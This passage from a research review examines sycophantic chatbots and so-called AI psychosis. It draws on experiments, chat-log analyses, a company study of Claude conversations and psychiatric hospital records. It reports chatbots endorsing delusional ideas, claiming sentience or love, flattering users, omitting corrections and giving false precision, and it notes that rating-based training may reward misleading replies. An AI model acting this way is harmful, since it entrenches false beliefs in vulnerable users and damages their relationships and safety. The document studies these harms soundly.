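### Agreement and political opinions

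*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which Americans talked briefly with chatbots about politics. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version told to validate their view, another with a version told to question it, and a third with a version given no instructions. A fourth group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

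Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and questioning chatbots made them less so. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions, which are closest to what people normally use, had no effect on attitudes.

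Chatbots that agree with people usually both tell them they are right and give them supporting facts. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, was an attempt to separate the two. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts explained most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation explained most of the enjoyment. Users who are wary of compliments could therefore still be swayed by a list of supporting evidence, much as selected examples misled people in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. The two can't be fully separated, though, because a list of facts that all favour the user's side also implies that the user is right.

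A smaller study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found less of an effect. In it, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from an "objective" one to one told to put agreement above accuracy. People changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions, and average confidence rose by similar amounts across them. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary one.

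With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects. The ordinary version also agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests, so the instruction to be sycophantic may not have changed the chatbot's behavior much.

### Agreement in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

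The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from those who didn't, on scales from 1 to 7.

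| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A warm style made no significant difference to these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

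All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that had validating language removed. In a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from those in the table, but the result suggests that disapproval may account for a good part of the gap there.

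In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so some of the people who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct.

### Mistaken ideas and missing corrections

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task in which ideas could be plainly wrong. They planted four errors in each of two machine-learning programs and asked 24 undergraduates to find out why the programs performed badly. Each student worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a chatbot that corrected mistaken ideas. If a student blamed something that wasn't a problem, the sycophantic chatbot would call the idea well-founded and help the student pursue it.

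With the correcting chatbot, students closed on average 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the best available score. With the sycophantic one they closed 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students could see the program's score, so they could check their ideas outside the conversation, but they couldn't tell from a poor score which idea to drop. The sample was small and results varied widely between students. The researchers had also encouraged students to form theories before asking for help, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

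The experiment that accompanied Conlon and Schwardmann's model had a more reassuring result. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions drawn from 30 types, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much tax someone owes. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then chatted for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or decided without chatting. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those with opposite leanings should end up further apart.

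The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the points it raised favoured the side the user already leaned towards. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. It also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the points favoured the user's side, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected sycophantic advice to widen the gap.

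The two studies are compatible. In the decision experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against the user's leaning, so people still heard reasons to change their minds, whereas Bo and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot tended to leave out the correction the student needed. Across the 30 decisions, the share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than its agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. That fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that selected facts strengthened opinions more than validation did. If the same holds in long conversations, the invented simulations may have done more to convince Allan Brooks than the compliments did.

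Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity. Few people care much which answer they lean towards in a tax calculation, but Brooks had begun to see himself as a discoverer.

### Why people accept flattery

Many people don't notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In the debugging study, 71% of students reported no difference between the two chatbots, and on average students rated both as equally helpful and reliable. In the political experiments, people saw validating chatbots as unbiased and questioning ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who think their own view is reasonable will naturally see a reply that matches it as balanced.

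Some users notice a chatbot's flattery and still like it. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or acted like a "yes man". Others valued the validation, often because nobody in their lives offered comparable support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses user discussions about ChatGPT, and classified about 10% of them as positive about its sycophancy and 9.5% as seriously concerned. Some users who liked the sycophancy compared it to accepted psychotherapy techniques. Another user, who had lost trust in ChatGPT, recalled that its flattery had left them "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed.

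When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, people rated the objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness on average, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The researchers can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

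People seem to want only so much agreement. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested the first replies of 102 other models. All favoured the user's side, but there was no trend towards more sycophancy after 2024.

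A person who wants comfort can accept flattery without taking it as evidence, but recognising flattery may not cancel its effect. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a review of research on sycophancy, cites Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's 2010 study "Insincere Flattery Actually Works", in which people read a shop's advertisement praising their sense of style. They discounted the praise when they thought about it, but kept a more favourable gut reaction to the shop. Real users who have been warned about sycophancy may therefore be less protected than the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model, who gives every agreeing reply exactly the weight it deserves. Experience with AI may help, since in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the ordinary chatbot brought opposing sides closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

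### Whether beliefs drift over weeks

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, but Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The rest used no chatbot.

People with the sycophantic chatbot did not become more certain of their views over the weeks, and they were no more certain than those with the neutral one. They also did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person, as Rathje and colleagues' participants had after a single conversation. But the sycophantic group did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group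 did but were slightly less satisfied with it (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

That change is small, but if users start taking their ideas to the chatbot first, other people could have less chance to question those ideas. The trial is a poor test of whether a single belief grows, because participants chose their topics from a list and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They were not developing one idea from day to day, as Brooks did.

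*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) did find drift in a much simpler task. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

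The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, which made the faces a poor guide to what someone would say. Suppose, in the extreme case, that the answers are random but 53% are "sad". A program that always predicts "sad" will be right 53% of the time, while one that predicts "sad" at random 53% of the time will be right only about 50% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on answers like these, it classified every set of faces as sad.

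A new group then did the task, seeing the biased program's answer after giving their own. Before they saw any of its answers, they had said "sad" 49.9% of the time. Their initial answers became more biased as they went on, rising from 50.7% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. The program had amplified a small human bias, and people who didn't have that bias acquired it by working with the program. When the program was accurate, working with it improved people's judgement.

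Chatbot companies also train models on human ratings, so a similar loop could operate across many users. It is less clear that the loop occurs within one person's conversation, because the model isn't retrained between messages. The task also left people unsure of what they had seen, which gave them good reason to learn from the program.

The largest test of gradual influence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two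 groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical amount of text naming the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

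The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although the small shift in overall attitude was barely statistically significant. The effect was weak partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But after adjusting for this, the researchers still estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive the arguments.

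Repeated arguments did not seem to strengthen the effect. It did not grow over the weekly surveys, and people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings got more than twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no further. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had talked about a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. This suggests that the influence faded, although the researchers had not assigned people to these groups at random. People in the treatment group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it.

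The trial is strong evidence against the idea that scattered remarks from a familiar chatbot gradually change someone's mind. It is less informative about delusional spirals, because the chatbot argued against what users believed, and opposition is more likely than agreement to trigger epistemic vigilance. A user whose chatbot agrees also has a reason to keep returning to the subject, as Brooks did.

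Long conversations on one subject are more like the open conversation, which did move people. But its 21-point effect doesn't carry over to spirals either, because it measured changes in people's position on a policy, whereas someone whose chatbot already agrees with them can only become surer or take the idea further. A chatbot can also move people away from false beliefs, as when it argues against a conspiracy theory. None of these trials had people develop a single false idea with an agreeing chatbot for weeks.

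### From a firmer opinion to a delusion

People in these experiments became more confident that they had been right in a quarrel, or slightly changed their views on a policy. Unlike delusions, which hardly anyone else shares, these are opinions that many other people would hold. Like most of the experiments on fluency and style, these didn't test whether people would keep their opinions after seeing decisive contrary evidence.

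None of the trials recruited people prone to delusions or reported results for them separately. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, because its effects held across differences in demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among people with weaker social ties. But these traits are poor measures of vulnerability to psychosis. A trial that gave vulnerable people a chatbot that agrees with their suspicions would be hard to justify, because it would risk causing the harm under study.

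Small average shifts could still matter if delusions are the far end of a continuum. Suppose that conviction in some odd idea follows a bell curve, and that people more than three standard deviations above the average count as deluded. About 1.3 people in 1,000 would be deluded. If everyone's conviction rose by 0.36 standard deviations, the effect of the open conversation, the number would triple to about 4.1 in 1,000. A rise of 0.034 would bring it only to about 1.5.

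Nobody knows whether conviction still follows a bell curve at that extreme, or whether people near the threshold would shift as much as everyone else. In Velez and colleagues' trial, the open conversation moved people with strong views somewhat less, if anything, though it argued against those views. If delusion instead needs a separate cause, such as disturbed dopamine release, the same average shift might produce no new cases among most users but many among the few who have that cause.

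## What records of real conversations show

Researchers can't ethically lead volunteers into a delusion to see how it develops. But some people who have been through one still have their whole conversation with the chatbot. These logs can cover months of talk about a belief the person cared about, which none of the experiments did.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some of the others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the model was recorded, it was mostly GPT-4o, which is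 now several generations old.

The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so their results can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions. Two of the 19 users account for almost half of the messages, and five supplied only one conversation each, so the main percentages are averages across users that count each person equally.

Nine of the logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Three users felt that someone was watching them. Two, like Allan Brooks, wanted to tell the authorities about a discovery.

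Some users came to believe in a story they had been telling with the chatbot. One began by discussing science fiction and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it after it wrote love letters. A third wrote mystical texts with the chatbot and eventually came to believe it was one of the beings in them. The published summaries of these cases are only a few sentences long, so it isn't clear whether the users forgot that they had asked for fiction or decided that the fiction had been true all along.

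In another case, a user tried to ground a discussion of whether the AI was sentient by citing articles and accounts from people they knew as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". False ideas sometimes started with the chatbot. One person's belief that they had invented a way to see the future was based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics.

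### Coding the messages

Moore and colleagues had almost 400,000 messages, too many to label by hand. They read samples of the logs, drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation", and used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label each message. They gave the model the message and the three before it, and it scored each code from 0 to 10. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes, including those about self-harm and violence.

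The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of messages. Given their rates of yes judgements, they would have agreed on about 48.9% by chance. The published kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.566. A similar measure of agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.613, so many of these judgements are hard for people too.

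The model missed few messages that people had labelled, but it labelled many that they had not. Among the 280 messages that the researchers picked at random, the model labelled 49, while a majority of the human annotators labelled 25. Its rates are therefore probably too high overall, though this varies a great deal by code.

| What the message did | Average share of messages | Human majority agreed with the model |
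|---|---|---|
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 times |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusional idea | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
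| User expressed isolation | 1.6% of user messages | 9 of 10 |

The figure for grand significance is the least reliable. A clear example of this category is a chatbot telling a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The three human raters never unanimously saw grand significance in any of the 20 test messages, and people agreed with the model on only four of the 13 messages it had labelled this way. If that proportion held throughout, the real share would be nearer 12%, though 13 messages are too few to be sure.

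The figure for sentience is more reliable, but the code is broad. It covers statements such as "This is emergence" and any message in which the chatbot attributed emotions to itself, including "I love you". Such messages appeared in all but one of the logs. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore says some users think they have found "a uniquely conscious chatbot". That belief is stronger than the vague sense, common in surveys, that a chatbot might feel something.

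These rates have no comparison group, because Moore and colleagues didn't code the logs of heavy users who came to no harm. They point out that several of the behaviours also occur in ordinary conversations. The chatbots encouraged their users in 65% of messages, and the figure might be much the same in ordinary conversations, such as those about planning a garden. Claims of sentience and endorsements of impossible ideas are presumably rarer in ordinary use, but this study can't show how much rarer.

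Two of the researchers checked every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and discouraged violence after 16.7% of the violent ones. One user, who believed that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

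### Romance, sentience and long conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked at which messages came before a long stretch of further conversation. For each code, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × fraction of the conversation already over

where "code" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio between the remaining lengths in the two cases. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Claims of sentience also went with longer conversations.

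The equation doesn't test whether declarations of love keep people talking, though they may. It compares messages at the same relative position in conversations of different lengths. A fifth of the way through, a conversation of 100 messages has 80 left, while one of 1,000 has 800. If the longer conversation contains more romance, romantic messages will be followed by more conversation on average, even if none of them made the user stay. The result therefore shows only that romance is more common in long conversations than in short ones.

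Attachment could also come before the long conversations, since a user who is already attached to a chatbot will talk to it for longer and express that attachment. The equation doesn't adjust for such differences. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. A developer could test this by randomly assigning some users to a version of its chatbot that doesn't declare love and comparing how long the two groups talk.

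The same problem affects a finding about how chatbots respond to romance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The usual rate comes from all the logs, including conversations about work, so part of the difference arises because both sides express romantic interest in romantic conversations.

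### Who influenced whom

Mehta and colleagues, including Moore, used the same 19 people's logs to study how delusional messages affect later ones. Their model, which supports the two-way feedback loop described earlier, has four paths of influence. A delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can make later delusional messages more likely, both from the same source and from the other.

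For the user's messages, the equation is

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the influence built up from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the influence built up from the user's own. Each new delusional message adds 1 to the corresponding total, which shrinks by a constant proportion at every turn. Each total is weighted by its own β. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

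The next table shows what the published estimates imply for a typical user. Each number is the factor by which a single delusional message multiplies the odds that a later message will be delusional.

| Path | The researchers' name | Effect on the next message | Effect on the third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | Belief mirroring | 3.5 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | Belief reinforcement | 1.7 | 1.10 |
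| User to the same user | Belief entrenchment | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot to itself | Self-consistency | 2.6 | 1.7 |

Users therefore had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and by the third message it was the stronger effect.

When delusional messages come close together, their effects add up, most strongly in the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional, and for about a quarter of its messages they multiplied the odds by more than seven. The chatbot's influence on the user, the user's on the chatbot, and the user's on their own later messages each raised the odds by between about 30% and 50%. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion.

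The finding is plausible, because a chatbot's own previous replies are part of the text it continues. But some of the effect could come from the topic. If a user and a chatbot discuss telepathy for an hour, delusional messages will follow one another whether or not each one encourages the next. Differences in how the two write could also make the chatbot look more influential. A convinced user might type only "go on", which endorses nothing explicitly, while a chatbot's long reply gives the coding model plenty to label.

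The word "longer" could also mislead, because the chatbot's influence on the user fell by half in less than one user message, and the model resets every total to zero when a new conversation starts. The model therefore describes how delusional talk spreads from message to message, but can't capture a belief that someone still holds the next morning. The study also didn't examine what happened when the chatbot corrected the user, which would be at least as useful to know.

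### A week of ordinary conversations

To estimate how common harm is, researchers need conversations that weren't selected for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders can't get, but the company was also studying its own product. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest.

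The researchers looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. They call it potential because a single conversation often doesn't show what the user ended up believing. They rated a conversation moderate if, for example, the chatbot validated questionable beliefs. They rated it severe if the chatbot confirmed delusional beliefs, such as belief in a government plot, or supplied made-up information.

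Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play. This exclusion is sensible because obvious fiction, such as a vampire romance, would otherwise look like a delusion. But it requires the rating model to judge from the text whether the user knows, which is the hardest thing to judge for people like the screenwriter who fell in love with a character. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their own model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

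Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on the belief. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of them still held the belief.

Rates this low are hard to measure accurately. The model's ratings of 50 conversations matched human ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is good, but if the model wrongly rated even one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe. In a test, the first filter also removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would make the measured rates too low.

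Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential. The number of people involved could be smaller, because a small group of heavy users could produce many of these conversations. One user whom Moore and colleagues studied had 984 conversations. The next section covers OpenAI's estimate of the number of users who show signs of psychosis.

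### Vulnerability, attachment and authority

The study also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely:

- **Vulnerability:** the user is in distress, for example because of a bereavement or a mental health crisis.
- **Attachment:** the user treats the chatbot as a partner or close friend.
- **Authority projection:** the user defers to the chatbot's judgement, in extreme cases addressing it as "Master" or as a god.
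- **Reliance and dependency:** the user struggles to get through the day without it.

Vulnerability was the factor most often severe, in about one conversation in 300. As each factor became more severe, conversations were generally more likely to have moderate or severe potential for harm, and those that did were more likely to show signs of actual harm. The link with actual harm was strongest for attachment and authority projection. These results don't show how closely each factor is tied to false beliefs in particular, because they also count conversations in which users let the chatbot make their moral judgements or personal decisions.

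The same model also rated both the factors and the harm from the same conversation, so a dramatic exchange could get high ratings on everything. Even so, the result fits the research on isolation, which suggests that what matters may be who else a person listens to. Someone who thinks the chatbot knows best has less reason to ask anyone else.

To find out how the distortion happened, the researchers grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it and coded a description of each group. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, such as giving an exact probability for something nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. The most common subject was an ordinary one: what another person was thinking or feeling, such as whether a colleague's glances meant love.

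In most of these conversations, users sought agreement and built on it, and the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users rarely asked the chatbot to test their beliefs. That finding may depend on how the rating model classified their questions, because the words alone can't show whether a person wants an honest answer or comfort. In one group of severe conversations about surveillance and stalking, users repeatedly asked "am I crazy?", which the study describes as seeking validation. Brooks and Chail asked chatbots much the same thing, and they seem to have wanted an honest answer at least some of the time.

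Validation may also be common without being what persuades people. In the experiments on political opinions and personal decisions, one-sided facts and arguments influenced people more than praise did. A chatbot that writes "CONFIRMED" above a list of coincidences supplies both validation and one-sided evidence, and a chat log can't separate their effects any better than those experiments did.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. But users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because they regretted it. Users who haven't noticed that they are wrong about the facts have no reason to complain. If a company trains its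 model on such ratings, it may be rewarding replies that mislead people.

### A study with simulated users

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used simulated users to test whether delusion-related language increases as a conversation continues. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. They gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five posts by each person and told it to reply in that person's style. Each simulated user then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families. The comparison group came mainly from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering.

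A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The scores rose steadily for users modelled on the first group and stayed level or fell for the others. The rise was steepest for doubts about whether the world is real and for compulsive reasoning. It was much smaller when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to the user's current score.

As in the simulated conversation about the missed lunch, a language model wrote both sides. The results may help developers test chatbots before release, but they don't show that the Reddit users' own language would have changed in the same way.

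The score is also a loose measure of delusion, and the researchers make no clinical claims. The classifier learned to tell posts in one set of forums from posts in the other, so a high score means that a message resembles posts in the first set. Someone who writes that the world feels unreal, and is frightened by the feeling because they know the world is real, could score highly without being deluded. The researchers also adapted some of the comparison conversations from existing collections of chats between people and AI, so the two groups weren't entirely alike.

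### Life outside the chat

Logs of real conversations show what both sides wrote and in what order. They can make clear whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a secret agency, a detail people may misremember a year later. But they contain almost nothing about the rest of the user's life.

Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses or health records for the 19 participants, and only four gave their age and gender. Fifteen appear to have mentioned a mental health condition of their own in at least five messages, but that count includes self-diagnoses and conditions with no particular link to psychosis. Human raters also agreed with only six of the ten messages that the model had labelled this way. Sleep, drugs and a family history of psychosis appear in a log only if the user mentions them. Sixteen users wrote of feeling alone or misunderstood at least five times, but the logs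 don't show whether a friend or relative was regularly arguing with them.

People can also write things they don't believe, or stop writing about things they still believe. Much of the evidence against a belief comes from outside the chat, and a log may not show whether the user still held the belief after seeing that evidence. The original log of someone like Brooks, who changed his mind after consulting a different chatbot, might end with a confrontation. If a user stopped typing, the log wouldn't show whether they had recovered or had become too ill to continue.

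Interviews can fill some of these gaps. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Moore and colleagues say that the accounts of participants who were in both studies match the logs. But all nine had come to see the experience as a spiral, and people who still hold their delusions would be unlikely to volunteer for a study with that name.

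The most important gap in these records is that they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The user with the faster-than-light theory might have dropped it within a week, or found an online forum whose members admired it just as much. If they were already becoming ill, they might have developed a different delusion. Comparing their log with those of equally heavy users who stayed well would show whether the chatbot had responded to them differently. The comparison couldn't show whether those responses made them ill, because a person who is becoming deluded also writes different messages, and the chatbot replies to those.

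## Patients, case reports and surveys: who is affected and how often

Hospital records contain much that chat logs leave out, including diagnoses, medication and earlier illness. They also show how many patients a hospital has treated, so researchers can work out how rare a problem is among those patients. But a chatbot appears in the records only if somebody mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down.

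### A search of hospital records in Tennessee

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes and removed accidental matches, which left 73 patients. For 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse, which Bergson and colleagues call AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. The other 17 had used a chatbot for something ordinary, such as finding recipes.

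The 28 patients with AI psychosis make up 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700. Only people with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, but the total also includes people who came for depression, anxiety or anything else. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the rate among them would be 20 times as high, about 0.26%.

The researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played, using four roles that Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous had proposed. Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, explains the roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

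| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Vanderbilt cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | It sets off symptoms in someone who was healthy before | 3 |
| Amplifier | It worsens symptoms the person already had | 18 |
| Co-author | It develops a harmful story with the user over time | 0 |
| Object | It becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

The two raters agreed on 83% of these judgements. If both used the roles in the proportions shown, they would have agreed on about 47% by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.68. That is respectable, but nobody has validated the ratings clinically, and both raters could have misread the same note in the same way. The roles also overlap, since a chatbot that a patient believes to be divine may also be confirming the belief. The raters probably found no co-authors because they were working from doctors' notes. A doctor may write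 that a patient "talks to ChatGPT about his mission", but readers would need the chat log to see which parts of the mission came from the patient and which from the chatbot.

### Why so many were in a first episode

For 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%), this was their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use and 18% of those with ordinary use. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests this is because the start of psychosis is confusing and people are "hungry for answers". This fits Kapur's account, in which a person first feels that things are strangely important and then looks for a reason.

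The comparison has weaknesses. All 73 patients were psychotic and had AI mentioned in their notes, so the study can't show how they differed from psychotic patients who never mentioned it, or from heavy chatbot users who stayed well. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history at a first meeting, so they are more likely to hear about a chatbot then. Patients who have been ill for years have many more notes in which a passing mention of using a chatbot for recipes might appear. Age doesn't explain the gap between AI psychosis and ordinary use, because the median ages were similar (27.5 and 29).

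The patients in a first episode of psychosis had not all been healthy before it. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. So at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode must have had earlier outpatient treatment, and at least five an earlier admission, which fits the small number of catalysts.

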